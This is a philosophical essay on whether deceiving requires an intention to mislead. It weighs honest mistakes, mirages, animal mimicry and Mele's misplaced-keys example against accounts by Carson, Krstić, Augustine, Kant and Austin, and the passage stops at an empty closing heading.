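# Deception without intent: whether misleading by accident or by appearance counts as deceiving

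## What deceiving is usually taken to require

To deceive someone is, broadly, to cause them to believe something false. Liars do it, and so do forgers, poker players and people who wear a police uniform without being police officers. Philosophers have mostly studied deception as a topic in ethics, where the typical deceiver is a person who misleads on purpose. Biologists, however, also describe the flashes of certain fireflies as deceptive, though a firefly presumably doesn't intend another firefly to believe anything. People use the word even more loosely in ordinary speech, as when they complain that their eyes or their memory deceived them. These uses raise the question of whether deceiving requires an intention to make someone believe a falsehood.

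Ruth thinks that her neighbour is out for the evening, but he is at home. Perhaps he parked his car two streets away so that she would think he was out. Perhaps a friend of theirs, who had muddled the dates, told her in good faith that he was at the theatre. Or perhaps nobody did anything, and the low sun on his window hid the lamp behind it. In each case Ruth forms the same false belief, on evidence that would have persuaded most people. Hardly anyone would deny that the neighbour deceived her if he hid his car, but people disagree about whether the friend did. Few would say that the sun deceived her, except as a figure of speech.

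### The dictionary definition and the traditional one

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false". On that definition the neighbour, the friend and the sunlight all deceive Ruth, because it doesn't restrict what causes the false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats this breadth as the definition's main defect. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive whoever sees it. A woman called Steffi would deceive Paul if she told him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he took her to mean C. S. Lewis. She would also deceive him if she wrongly believed that there was no philosophy talk on Friday, told him so, and he believed her.

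In the talk about Lewis, Steffi misleads Paul inadvertently: he takes her words in a way she did not mean. About Friday she misleads him mistakenly, by passing on a falsehood that she sincerely believes. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes clear that excluding these cases takes two different changes to the dictionary definition. Adding the word "intentionally" excludes the Lewis case, since Steffi never meant Paul to think of C. S. Lewis. It does not exclude the Friday case, because there Steffi does intend Paul to have the belief he ends up with, but doesn't know that it is false. Excluding that case takes a further clause about what the deceiver believes, which gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

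Philosophers have since disputed most of the other words in the definition. Thomas Carson's 2010 version, as Cohen quotes it in *Manipulation and Deception* (2020), requires only that the deceiver not believe the falsehood himself. Under this version, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives a woman if he persuades her that it is and turns out to be wrong. Carson's version also covers keeping someone in a false belief that she already has. James Mahon added that the deceiver must work by supplying evidence, so a surgeon who implants a belief in English vampires does not deceive his patient, but the writer of a bogus treatise on them may well deceive his readers. Mahon later softened on this point, granting in *Lying and Deception*, his review of Carson's 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that operating on a sleeping person's brain should at least be considered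 as a possible case of deception.

These amendments all keep the word "intentionally". In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much broader definition that dropped the requirement of intention. It covered allowing a false belief as well as causing one, and it included the loss or prevention of true beliefs.

### How deceiving differs from lying

Lying is traditionally defined as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. A statement requires language or some other conventional sign, but deceiving does not. In an example from Kant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. He states nothing, but if the thief believes the man is going away, the man has deceived him. One can also deceive with a true statement, by choosing it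 because the hearer will draw a false conclusion from it.

"Deceive" is what Gilbert Ryle called a success verb, since you have deceived someone only if they end up with a false belief. Lying does not require this. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, believing this to be false and wanting Nicole to accept it, she has lied even if Nicole does not believe her. A lie need not even be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta, under interrogation, says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes that the comrade is somewhere else, but the man happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied to the guards on the traditional definition, but he did not deceive them about where his comrade was.

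That is why there is much more dispute about whether deceiving requires intent than about whether an honest mistake can be a lie. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes false or at least does not believe true. He holds this even though he thinks some liars don't wish to deceive, such as a witness who testifies falsely out of fear of the defendant and doesn't care whether the jury believes him. Ruth's friend was sincere, so he did not lie, but he may still have deceived her.

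"Deceive" is a success verb, meaning that it requires a result, but this also leaves open whether deceiving requires intent. Some verbs that require a result, such as "wake" and "offend", can describe something done by accident, while others, such as "swindle", cannot. The disagreement is in effect about which of these verbs "deceive" resembles.

### Who allows unintended deceiving

Raphael Demos, Gary Fuller, Chisholm and Feehan, Jonathan Adler and Bernard Gert all hold that a person can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. Leonard Linsky, Winston van Horne, Annette Barnes, Carson, Jennifer Saul and Paul Faulkner hold that nobody can. Cohen sides with the second group and, in a passing remark not based on a count, describes it as the vast majority of thinkers. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025), a critic of the requirement of intent, also calls it the predominant view.

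Those who hold that deceiving requires intention still need a word for what Steffi does to Paul. Carson proposes "mislead", which he uses for causing false beliefs whether or not anyone intends it, so deceiving is only one way of misleading. This usage lets both camps describe a case before they argue about it, but it doesn't give those who think deceiving can be unintentional a reason to stop using "deceive" for such cases. Some of them appeal to ordinary English. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Departing from interpersonal models and related issues* rejects the assumption that deceiving is intentional by definition, partly because of phrases such as "unless I am deceived".

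Carson concedes that no definition of deception will fit everyone's intuitions about every case. He defends his own on ethical grounds, arguing that the "morally salient feature" of deception is intentionally causing false beliefs that one does not hold oneself. This is a fair reason for a moral philosopher to define deception that way, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know why fireflies flash as they do.

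### The Error Condition

In *Deception*, which is mainly about biology, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) give a more general argument for adding something to the dictionary definition. Their "Error Condition" says that a definition of deception must distinguish it from mere error, since someone can have a false belief or misperceive something without being deceived. They regard this as an uncontroversial requirement on any account of deception.

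In that wording it probably is. Even Chisholm and Feehan could accept it, because their definition requires one person to cause or allow another's error, and nobody did that when the sun hid the lamp. Krstić's requirement is stronger. He writes that a satisfactory analysis needs a non-arbitrary way to rule out cases where someone misleads another by accident or by mistake. He calls it an accident if something external intervenes, as when a man who wants to text a smiling face trips and presses a sad one. He calls it a mistake if the act itself is at fault, as when someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia tells someone else so.

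The stronger requirement implies that Ruth's friend did not deceive her, so philosophers who think the friend did would reject it, and it can't be used as neutral ground against them. It is appealing because if every sincere report that turns out false counts as deception, the word means little more than passing an error from one person to another, and we would still need a separate term for what the neighbour did with his car.

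Intention easily satisfies even the strong requirement. If the neighbour meant Ruth to believe that he was out, it was no accident that she believed it. But Artiga and Paternotte add a second condition, the Extensional Condition, which says to prefer an account that covers the cases treated as deception in science and common sense. A predatory firefly that imitates the mating flashes of another species is, they say, clearly deceiving the males it attracts, and it surely lacks intentions. The two conditions together create a dilemma, because a definition without intention seems to count mere error as deception, while one that requires intention excludes most animals and all plants.

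Strictly, the traditional definition excludes animals as deceivers. Anything capable of belief can be deceived, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions infants, dogs and possibly chimpanzees. Simpler creatures may not meet even that condition. It is doubtful that a male firefly has beliefs at all, so biologists speak of misinformation where philosophers speak of false belief.

The dilemma is less forceful than the word suggests, because Artiga and Paternotte do not treat the Extensional Condition as binding. They treat it as a virtue in an account, which other virtues could outweigh. Most people who study human deception keep intention and give up on a common theory, which is a coherent position. Artiga and Paternotte think this gives up too much, for several reasons. Traits that evolved by natural selection seem to have purposes much as intentional actions do. It may be hard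 to tell whether monkeys and apes act with intention, so a theory that divides the field at that point leaves some cases without a clear place. Biologists also already rely on the human case. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, for example, identify animal deception as behaviour that has the effects of deception but not necessarily the mental equipment that it would require in people.

A defender of the traditional definition can reply to the last of these reasons that biologists have borrowed a word, as physicists borrowed "work", and that the borrowed use tells us little about the original. The point about monkeys and apes is harder to dismiss, though the difficulty of detecting an intention doesn't show whether it exists.

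### Four candidates for the missing ingredient

The other side of the dilemma also has a gap. A definition that doesn't require intention counts mere error as deceiving only if no other condition excludes it, and there are several proposals for a condition that might.

On what is still the standard account of deception by people, a person deceives when she misleads someone and means to produce the false belief. Biologists commonly appeal to benefit instead, and count a misleading signal as deceptive when its sender systematically gains from the response. Artiga and Paternotte, and later Krstić, appeal to function, which means roughly that misleading must be the effect that explains why the trait or behaviour exists. The last account is based on fault, so that a person deceives if she is responsible for the false belief she causes, whether or not she meant to cause it.

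The proposal about fault comes from a dispute in medical ethics. Hardman (2023), in *Unintentional deception still deceives*, had offered a broad definition of deception for clinical practice, and Colgrove objected that it was implausible because it did not involve intention. Hardman agreed that the definition needed narrowing, but wanted to narrow it by responsibility instead. Intention, benefit and function each explain why the false belief was no coincidence, whereas fault is a reason to hold someone answerable for it. A person can be answerable even for a coincidence, for instance by failing to check a date they had every reason to check. On this view, the verdict on Ruth's friend would depend on how careless he was.

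### What turns on the answer

Whether the friend counts as a deceiver matters partly because of blame. Cohen argues that deception is normally morally worse than manipulation, and if the word carries that kind of weight, calling the friend a deceiver accuses him of something. But the wrong may not depend on the word. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, start from the desire that people have, for its own sake, not to hold false beliefs. If there is a duty to further other people's welfare, and if getting what one desires is part of welfare, then causing a false belief is often directly wrong, apart from any further harm it does. That argument concerns the false belief and the desire it frustrates, so it would seem to give the friend a reason to be careful with his dates whatever we call him.

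The choice also affects explanation. When a false belief comes about by accident, there is little more to explain and no particular reason to expect another. Krstić points out that where senders regularly profit from false signals, some mechanism such as selection pressure reinforces the sending, so one should expect more of them. A biologist who treated the two cases alike would miss this difference, which is a reason unrelated to blame for requiring something beyond the false belief.

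Krstić wants a single account of deception that covers people, animals and self-deception. Requiring intention causes a well-known difficulty for self-deception, because someone who deceives herself on purpose would have to set out to believe what she already thinks false while hiding the plan from herself. Krstić takes this as a further reason to look for the common element in function. But there may be no common element, and the planner, the firefly and the self-deceiver may share only a name and a family resemblance. Fehige and Wessels remark that necessary and sufficient conditions have proved hard to find even for one person deceiving another.

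## A mirage: a false belief with no deceiver

Ruth formed a false belief when the low sun hid her neighbour's lamp, and nobody led her to it. Road mirages have the same effect on drivers, and they are easier to examine because the false appearance remains even after one learns what causes it. If a mirage deceives people, deceiving requires neither an intention nor a deceiver. If it doesn't, the dictionary definition is too broad and needs a further condition.

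### How a dry road comes to look wet

On a hot day the sun heats the tarmac, which heats the air just above it. This air is less dense than the cooler air higher up, and light travels slightly faster through it, so light passing from cooler into hotter air bends a little away from the hotter side. Light from the sky near the horizon comes down towards the road at a very shallow angle and bends more and more as it enters the hotter layers, until it levels out just above the surface and curves up again. Some of it reaches a driver's eyes, and he sees a bright patch of sky where he expects to see road.

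The hot air bends light only slightly. If the air at the road surface is thirty degrees Celsius hotter than the air at the driver's eye level, only light approaching the road at an angle of less than about half a degree will bend back up. The patch therefore always lies well over a hundred metres ahead and retreats as the car approaches. It shimmers because the hot air is unsteady.

A puddle would look much the same from that distance, since it also reflects the sky. The driver has seen many wet roads and has never heard of mirages, so he judges that there is water ahead. He is wrong, although his eyes are working properly. A camera on the dashboard would record the same bright patch.

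His passenger does know about mirages. The road looks just as wet to her, but she doesn't believe there is water on it. The mirage misleads him but not her, so the road's appearance is distinct from what someone concludes from it.

The road still looks wet to the passenger even when she knows it is dry. In the *Transcendental Dialectic* of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant gives the example of an astronomer who can't prevent the moon from looking larger as it rises but isn't fooled by the illusion. Edward (2011) examines an argument that starts from this persistence. If an illusion persists after we learn that it is one, then what we learned seems not to have affected our perception, so at least some of our theories must not affect perception. Whether or not that follows in general, it fits the passenger, whose knowledge affects what she believes about the road but not how it looks.

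### "Deceived by the senses"

People would naturally say that the driver's senses deceived him, which, taken literally, makes his eyes the deceiver. Philosophers have more often discussed the phrase using the example of an oar that looks broken where it enters the water. In *True Religion* (about 390), translated in *On Christian Belief* (2019), Augustine denies that the eyes deceive anyone about the oar. They can only pass on to the mind how they are affected, and since water differs from air, an oar ought to affect them differently in each. An eye that showed the oar in water as straight would be faulty. If someone thinks the oar is broken, Augustine says, he has judged badly and his eyes are not at fault.

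Another passage of *True Religion* describes something close to the passenger's position. According to the older translation in Augustine's *Earlier Writings* (1953), we can understand through reason why the oar must look crooked and why the eyes must see it that way, but through sight we can tell only that it looks crooked.

Kant defends the senses on similar grounds. In his view they never err, but only because they make no judgements, and only judgements can be true or false. He suggests that we blame the senses anyway because we often think we have perceived directly what we have in fact inferred. The driver would say that he saw water, but he saw a bright, shimmering patch and inferred the water so quickly that he didn't notice the inference.

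Augustine's remark about the bad judge seems too harsh for this case. A driver who has never heard of mirages and slows down for a shining patch on the road judges as a sensible person would. One can agree that the error lies in his judgement without thinking he judged carelessly.

A more basic objection to this defence of the senses is that perceptual experience may itself represent the world as being a certain way. Wilson writes in *Are the Senses Silent?* that many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold this view, though they rarely argue for it in detail. On this view, the driver's experience might already represent the road as wet, and so be inaccurate, before he judges anything. Charles Travis, whose argument Wilson discusses, denies that experiences represent the world in this way. If Travis is wrong, Kant's claim that there is no error in the senses is too strong. But an inaccurate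 experience still wouldn't be a deception, because the passenger has the same experience without forming a false belief.

J. L. Austin thought that the phrase "deceived by the senses" covered too many different things to support a theory. In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), he criticised A. J. Ayer's argument that we are directly aware only of "sense data", the appearances themselves, and never of physical objects. According to the summary of Austin's lectures in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning* (Lawlor 2017), Ayer thought ordinary people believe that we are deceived exactly when we fail to perceive a material object. Austin replied that common sense recognises several kinds of case.

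Someone looking at an oar in water does see an oar, and is wrong at most about its shape, but a driver looking at a mirage has no water on the road to see. Austin conceded that mirages suited Ayer's argument better than sticks in water did. He asked why a straight stick should have to look straight on every occasion, and added that a stick in water doesn't look exactly like a bent stick out of it. He first suggested that one could probably tell a mirage from an oasis in a similar way, but later withdrew the suggestion. He also pointed out that things of quite different kinds can look alike, as a piece of soap can look just like a lemon. Hot air can likewise look like a puddle, and the likeness alone gives no reason to suppose that anything is wrong with the driver's eyes or that anyone is trying to deceive the driver.

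Lawlor also reports Austin's distinction between saying how things seem, which already expresses a judgement, and saying how they look, which need not. The passenger in the car can say that the road looks wet while denying that it seems wet to her, whereas the driver would say that it both looks and seems wet.

So "deceived by the senses" can describe the driver accurately without implying that his eyes did anything wrong. It is easy to read the phrase as blaming them because "by" often introduces whoever did something, as in "robbed by a stranger", but it can also introduce a mere cause, as in "delayed by fog".

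### The argument from the mirage

If the eyes are not the deceiver, the only remaining candidate is the mirage itself. The argument against the dictionary definition follows.

1. If causing a false belief were enough for deceiving, then anything that caused someone to have a false belief would deceive that person.
2. The mirage caused the driver to believe, falsely, that there was water on the road.
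3. So if causing a false belief were enough, the mirage would have deceived the driver.
4. The mirage did not deceive the driver.
5. So causing a false belief is not enough, and deceiving requires something more.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise only spells out what "enough" means. That leaves the second and the fourth.

Augustine and Kant don't give us a good reason to reject the second. If the error lies in the driver's judgement, one might argue that he caused his own false belief and the mirage merely gave him the opportunity. But nearly all deception works through the victim's own judgement, except in unusual cases such as a surgeon implanting a belief directly. When Ruth's neighbour hid his car, she also had to conclude that he was out. If her judgement prevented anything else from counting as a cause of her belief, the neighbour wouldn't have deceived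 her either.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies on the same intuition in its example of a white object that looks red, which it takes from Paul Faulkner. The mirage is a clearer example because no person causes it, whereas a person is often responsible for coloured light. For example, a visitor to a photographer's darkroom may mistake a white cup for a red one under the red lamp. The photographer helped to cause the false belief by turning on the lamp, although he did so only to protect his paper. Philosophers who think that people can deceive inadvertently might say that he deceived the visitor.

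### Could appearances literally deceive?

Someone might reject the fourth premise by arguing that we may mean it literally when we say that appearances deceive. A rockfall can literally kill a climber, although it can't murder one, because murder requires intent. If "deceive" works like "kill", then the mirage literally deceives the driver, in a weaker sense that implies nothing about purposes or blame.

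Augustine gives an early version of this reply in the same work where he defends the eyes. To lie, he says, is to wish to seem what you are not. If people take you for something you are not and you never wished it, you are deceiving them but not lying. A liar must have the will to deceive, even if nobody believes him, while a deceiver must succeed. The look of a physical thing can't lie, because it has no will, but Augustine implies that it does deceive those who take the thing for what it is not. On these terms, the mirage deceives the driver but not his passenger, and a person can deceive without meaning to.

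He does not consistently support this view, however. These pages are mainly about people who look for God in the beauty of physical things, and the oar is only an illustration. A little later he says that falsehood does not come from things being deceptive, because they show the senses only their own appearance. In a note to the passage on lying, his translator warns that English doesn't distinguish the liar from the deceiver in this way.

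Augustine's *Soliloquies*, a dialogue with Reason that he wrote a few years earlier, also sorts the cases differently. Reason calls "fallacious" whatever has a certain appetite for deceiving, which only something with a soul can have. The appetite comes from reason in human beings and from nature in animals such as the fox. The dipped oar belongs to another class, along with mirror images, paintings and dreams, which "tend to be" something and are not. Reason distinguishes willing to be false from being unable to be true. On this account, a mirror can hold a true image of a man only if it holds a false man. Similarly, the bright patch on the road is a true image of the sky and a false puddle.

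The two works need not contradict each other. "Fallacious" in the *Soliloquies* describes what a creature wants to do, whereas "deceiving" in *True Religion* describes what happens to the person misled. Both uses are intelligible, and that helps the objector, who needs only one literal sense in which the mirage deceives.

Suppose we grant the objector that "deceive" can mean no more than causing a false belief. The fourth premise is false in that sense, so the argument has to be about a stronger sense, in which the neighbour who hid his car deceived Ruth and the sun did not. The argument still shows that deceiving in the stronger sense requires more than causing a false belief. The objector can answer that there is no stronger sense. On his view, the neighbour did exactly what the sun did, but on purpose, much as a murderer and a rockfall can both kill but only the murderer intends to. The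 argument can't refute him without assuming that there is a stronger sense, which he denies.

The objection to his usage is that "deceive" would come to mean the same as "mislead". Every error with an outside cause would be a deception, so the word would no longer satisfy the Error Condition. Defenders of unintended deceiving generally don't need a usage that broad. Even Chisholm and Feehan's definition requires a person behind the error, and a mirage has none. The fourth premise can therefore appeal to people on both sides of the dispute about intention, which is about as much support as one can expect for such a claim.

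### What else a mirage lacks

The mirage misleads the driver without deceiving him. It obviously lacks an intention to mislead, but it also lacks a good deal else, so this argument alone does not establish the traditional definition.

A misleading animal benefits from its victim's mistake, but nothing benefits when the driver sees water and slows down. The layer of hot air doesn't have the function of misleading anyone either. It forms because the sun heats the tarmac, and it would form even if no driver had ever believed in the water. Some insects, by contrast, look like twigs because natural selection favoured the resemblance. Nobody else is at fault for the driver's false belief. Augustine would blame the driver himself, but the proposal about fault concerns someone who is answerable for another person's false belief.

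So all four proposals give the right verdict on the mirage. The argument rules out the view that a false belief is enough for deception, but it gives no reason to prefer one addition over another. To find out which is needed, we have to look at cases that have some of the things the mirage lacks but not others.

Suppose that a café beside the road sells more cold drinks because drivers stop to look for the water. The café's owner benefits from the false belief but did not produce the appearance, so this is no objection to a theory on which deceiving requires the sender to benefit. Or suppose that the local council knows that drivers brake sharply at this spot and has put off erecting a warning sign for years. The council may be partly answerable for what the driver believes, but it would be odd to say that it deceived him. Since the council only failed to prevent his belief, a supporter of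 the fault proposal can say that it did not deceive him because it did not cause the belief.

### The fake rabbit

Annette Barnes offers a better comparison, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A shy rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden. Alyce wants to make sure that Evelyn believes she is seeing a rabbit there, one way or another, so she puts a fake rabbit in the garden. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Barnes judges that Alyce has deceived Evelyn.

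What Evelyn sees from her window is very like the mirage. It looks like something it is not, her eyes work properly, and she draws a reasonable but false conclusion. Yet most people who hesitate to say that the mirage deceived the driver would readily say that Alyce deceived Evelyn. The difference must lie in how the appearance came about.

Barnes was objecting to the traditional definition's clause about what the deceiver knows or believes. When the phone rings, Alyce can't tell whether Evelyn is looking at the fake rabbit or the real one, so she neither knows nor believes that Evelyn is mistaken. If Evelyn had been looking at the real rabbit, she would have been right, and Alyce would not have deceived her about it, even though Alyce would have done exactly the same thing for the same reason. According to the encyclopedia, the objection is not necessarily compelling. A defender of the traditional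 definition might say that Alyce did plan for Evelyn to have a false belief, since she intended Evelyn to take the fake for a live animal if she noticed it first. Carson's version, which covers the man who has no idea whether the bridge is safe, covers Alyce too.

Either way, the intention stays in the definition, and the contrast with the mirage seems to favour keeping it. But Alyce differs from the mirage in more than intention. She also seems to be to blame for Evelyn's mistake, and she benefits from it in a sense, because she gets what she wanted. She also placed the fake rabbit so that it would be mistaken for a real one, which gives it something like the function of misleading. A supporter of any of the four proposals can therefore explain why Alyce is a deceiver and the mirage is not.

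To separate a person's involvement from an intention to deceive, we can keep the fake rabbit but take away Alyce's plan. Suppose she buys a stone rabbit because she likes it and leaves it on the lawn she shares with Evelyn, without thinking about how it might look from upstairs. Evelyn sees the same shape and forms the same false belief. Those who think deceiving requires an intention will say that Alyce has merely misled her. Those who think people can deceive inadvertently may say that Alyce has deceived her, perhaps depending on whether Alyce ought to have known better. The mirage doesn't help us decide between these views, because it involves no one who could have been careless or meant well.

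## The keys on the desk: honest statements that are false

Alyce put a stone rabbit on the lawn without thinking about what it would lead Evelyn to believe. Speakers usually do think about what their hearers will believe. When they pass on a falsehood in good faith, they believe it themselves and cause their hearers to believe it, as they intended.

In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) describes telling his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but he was wrong, and his son believed him. Mele concludes that he deceived his son, even though he believed what he said and didn't intend to deceive him.

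Ruth's friend did much the same when he mixed up the dates and told her that her neighbour was at the theatre. Mele adds an argument that "deceive" is a correct word for this. He needed one because he was writing about self-deception, which looks impossible if deceivers must know the truth and mislead on purpose. He uses the keys as a counterexample to both requirements.

### The argument from usage

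Mele starts from the sentence "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car." Someone who says this is allowing for a mistake and needn't suspect that anyone has tricked them, so "deceived" can mean "mistaken". Citing the Oxford English Dictionary, Mele says that the active verb has a corresponding use, in which to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. In this sense, people can deceive without meaning to and without disbelieving what they say.

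The phrase about the car, "unless I am deceived", is weak evidence by itself, because "deceived" may be one of the many English participles whose meanings have drifted from their verbs. "Mistaken", for example, looks like a passive, but "she mistook me" doesn't mean that she caused me to make a mistake.

The argument therefore rests mostly on the dictionary's definition of "deceive", which omits intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same dictionary defines lying as making a false statement "with the intention to deceive". Its editors evidently mentioned intention when they thought a word required it, so they may not have left it out of "deceive" merely for brevity. This somewhat supports Mele's view.

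Krstić accepts that "deceived" can mean "mistaken" and that people can cause false beliefs unintentionally, but he denies that Mele's conclusion follows. He argues that Mele also needs the premise that deceiving someone is the same as causing them to believe a falsehood. Krstić thinks that premise is false, because people also come to believe falsehoods by misperceiving or miscalculating, which is not deception.

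This reply doesn't quite answer Mele's argument. Mele has already said that the word has weaker and stronger senses, and he says only that he deceived his son "in the sense identified". In the weak sense, the premise Krstić rejects is true by definition. Krstić's examples don't show otherwise. Misperceiving happens to the person who ends up wrong, and Mele could say that whatever caused the misperception deceived that person, as when people say that their eyes deceived them. Krstić would have to show that the active verb has no such sense, or that this use is a figure of speech, like saying that a phone has died. It isn't enough to point out that deceiving in the strong sense requires more than causing a false belief.

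But Mele's argument shows only that he deceived his son in a weak sense, the same sense in which the road mirage deceived the driver. Someone who denies that an honest mistake is deception normally has a stronger sense in mind, so they can accept this conclusion and have no disagreement with Mele about the keys.

Mele was arguing against people who say that unintended deceiving is impossible by definition, so he needed only one legitimate sense of "deceive" that allows it. He doesn't claim that this sense is the most important, and he grants that both requirements would be acceptable as claims about stereotypical cases of one person deceiving another. He appeals to definitions mostly to answer opponents who rely on them. He is sceptical about using dictionaries to define self-deception, since anyone who does so still has to decide which sense of "deceive" suits the subject.

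A sense of "deceive" between the two, covering sincere speakers but not mirages, would help those who think that Ruth's friend deceived her. Such a sense is easy to state: a person deceives someone else when something she says or does causes them to have a false belief. It is harder to tell whether English speakers use the word that way or whether a philosopher invented the sense to fit such cases.

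Ordinary usage gives mixed evidence about whether deceiving requires intent. "My informant was perfectly honest, but he deceived me about the date" sounds wrong, or at least in need of explanation, whereas "he misled me about the date" sounds fine. But "I'm afraid I deceived you without meaning to" is reasonable English, unlike the same sentence with "swindled". Mele himself seems to feel that the word needs qualifying. In his *Self-deception* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father misreads an encyclopedia article and unknowingly repeats the error to his child. Mele writes that the father has deceived the child "in one legitimate sense of the word".

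Other writers take the opposite usage for granted. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* says it is generally understood that people may mislead each other inadvertently, but that "one always deceives another on purpose". It adds that this basic sense may not capture some subtleties.

### Two donkeys

Krstić's second objection, in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), is that Mele misled his son about the keys by mistake, and that misleading by mistake is not deceiving. He takes his account of mistakes from J. L. Austin's "A Plea for Excuses", which distinguishes mistakes from accidents with a story about two donkeys.

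Two neighbours each own a donkey, and the animals graze in the same field. One of the men decides to shoot his. He shoots a donkey he takes to be his own, then finds that it was his neighbour's. He shot his neighbour's donkey by mistake. Suppose instead that he aims at his own donkey, but it moves as he fires and the bullet hits his neighbour's. Then he shot his neighbour's donkey by accident. Krstić adds a variant, based on Austin's remarks about errors, in which the man aims at his own donkey and hits the other one because he is a poor shot.

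The man who makes a mistake hits the donkey he aims at, but he has wrongly taken it for his own before he fires. The man who has an accident knows which donkey is his, but something outside his control spoils the shot.

In communication, Krstić counts calling Sydney the capital of Australia as a mistake and sending a sad face by a slip as an accident. His example of an error is someone who believes that Iraq has weapons of mass production but misspeaks and says "weapons of mass destruction". For simplicity, he counts such errors as mistakes.

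In the Sydney case, the speaker gives the hearer the belief he wanted her to have, and his only failure is that the belief is false, whereas in the sad face case he gives her a belief he never wanted her to have. The keys case is like the Sydney case. Krstić observes that Mele wanted his son to believe that the keys were on the desk, so it was no mistake or accident that his son came to believe it. The mistake was that the belief was false.

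Some cases are hard to classify. Krstić treats the slip that produces the sad face as an accident because something external interfered. That fits a man on a bus who presses the wrong key when the driver brakes. But if his thumb is merely clumsy, he seems more like the man who is a poor shot. An accident can also lead to a mistake. In Mele's encyclopedia example, the father accidentally misreads the article, believes the falsehood, and tells it to his child.

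Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, questions whether Austin's distinction holds up. He examines it through Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, where a fatal accident leads to a mistake that shapes the plot. In his view, the novel's events both challenge and vindicate Austin.

None of this affects the verdict on Mele, because Krstić excludes all three kinds of case from deception. But the donkey examples don't by themselves justify excluding any of them. The man who shot his neighbour's donkey by mistake did shoot it, which is why he owes his neighbour an apology. Saying "by mistake" explains how he came to shoot it but doesn't deny that he did. If "deceive" works the same way, Mele deceived his son by mistake, so Krstić needs a reason to think it works differently.

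### The prowler

Mele could mean his son to have the belief without meaning to mislead him, even though he did only one thing. Donald Davidson gave the standard example of how this can happen. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson says the man has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways.

The man intentionally turned on the light but did not intentionally alert the prowler. The University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of notes on Davidson's article, explains the difference by the fact that he wanted to turn on the light and did not want to alert a prowler. An action is therefore intentional under some descriptions and not under others, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was intentional without saying which description we mean.

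Mele uses similar examples when he replies to critics. Al flips a light switch and starts an electrical fire. Bob punches Al's arm and ruptures some capillaries. Both act intentionally, but Al does not intentionally start the fire, and Bob does not intentionally rupture the capillaries. For Mele, doing something intentionally requires aiming at it, either for its own sake or as a means to, or part of, something else. Punches very often rupture capillaries, and he includes that example to show that even a close connection between an act and its result doesn't mean the person was aiming at the result.

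We can also describe what Mele did in several ways. He told his son where he thought the keys were, caused his son to believe they were on the desk, and caused his son to believe something false. He did the first two intentionally, but not the third, because he didn't know he was doing it. Alerting the prowler was unintended for the same reason.

This explains why the traditional definition needs its clause about what the deceiver knows or believes. "Intentionally causing a false belief" can mean intentionally causing a belief that is in fact false, which Mele did, or aiming to make someone believe something false, which he did not. Requiring the deceiver to believe that the statement is false excludes Mele on either reading, and so does Carson's weaker requirement that the deceiver not believe the statement.

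Davidson's example shows how someone can mislead unintentionally while doing something intentional, but it doesn't settle whether Mele deceived his son. The man did alert the prowler, although he didn't mean to, because "alert" can describe an act by its result alone. "Ambush" can't, since if the man had happened to walk in and knock over a prowler waiting behind the door, he would not have ambushed him. The example doesn't show whether "deceive" is more like "alert" or more like "ambush".

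### Deceiving as success

Krstić argues that "deceive" has to exclude mistakes because mistakes are failures, "whereas, when you deceive someone, you succeed in doing something". Mele was trying to inform his son and failed, so by this argument he didn't deceive him.

This is partly right, since "deceive" is a success verb, and nobody would say that Mele had deceived his son if his son had not believed him. But a verb can require a result without requiring that anyone intended it. For example, a walker can't find an old coin that stays buried, but if she kicks it up, she has found it even if she wasn't looking for anything.

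"Offend" is closer to Mele's case, because one can offend somebody by failing at something else. A guest who is trying to be pleasant congratulates his host on how thin he has become, not knowing that the host is ill. The same remark fails to please the host and offends him. Similarly, Mele's failure to inform his son is compatible with his having deceived him. To call the act a failure is to compare it with what Mele was trying to do, and calling it deception may not involve that comparison.

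Krstić could say that he means success in the fuller sense of achieving an aim. That would exclude Mele's view, but only by assuming that deceivers always have an aim, which Mele denies. Krstić also can't make the usual assumption that this aim is to mislead, because he thinks that people, like fireflies, can deceive without intending to mislead anyone.

He would presumably say that deceptive behaviour succeeds by doing what it has the function of doing, and that Mele's remark about the keys didn't succeed in that way because misleading wasn't its function. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the functional theory of deception, so it can't be an independent argument for it. A reader who doesn't already accept that all deception has a function has no more reason to think that deceiving requires one than to think that finding or offending does.

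A better linguistic argument for Krstić's side comes from the phrase "by mistake". "He offended her by mistake" naturally means that he didn't intend to offend anyone. "He swindled her by mistake" doesn't naturally mean that he didn't intend to swindle anyone. If it makes sense at all, it means that he intended to swindle somebody else. "He deceived her by mistake" seems to invite a similar reading, in which he meant to deceive someone else. But "he deceived her without meaning to" is much easier to understand in the way Mele wants. The verb's meaning may be less settled than philosophers on either side suppose.

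### Evidence about ordinary speakers

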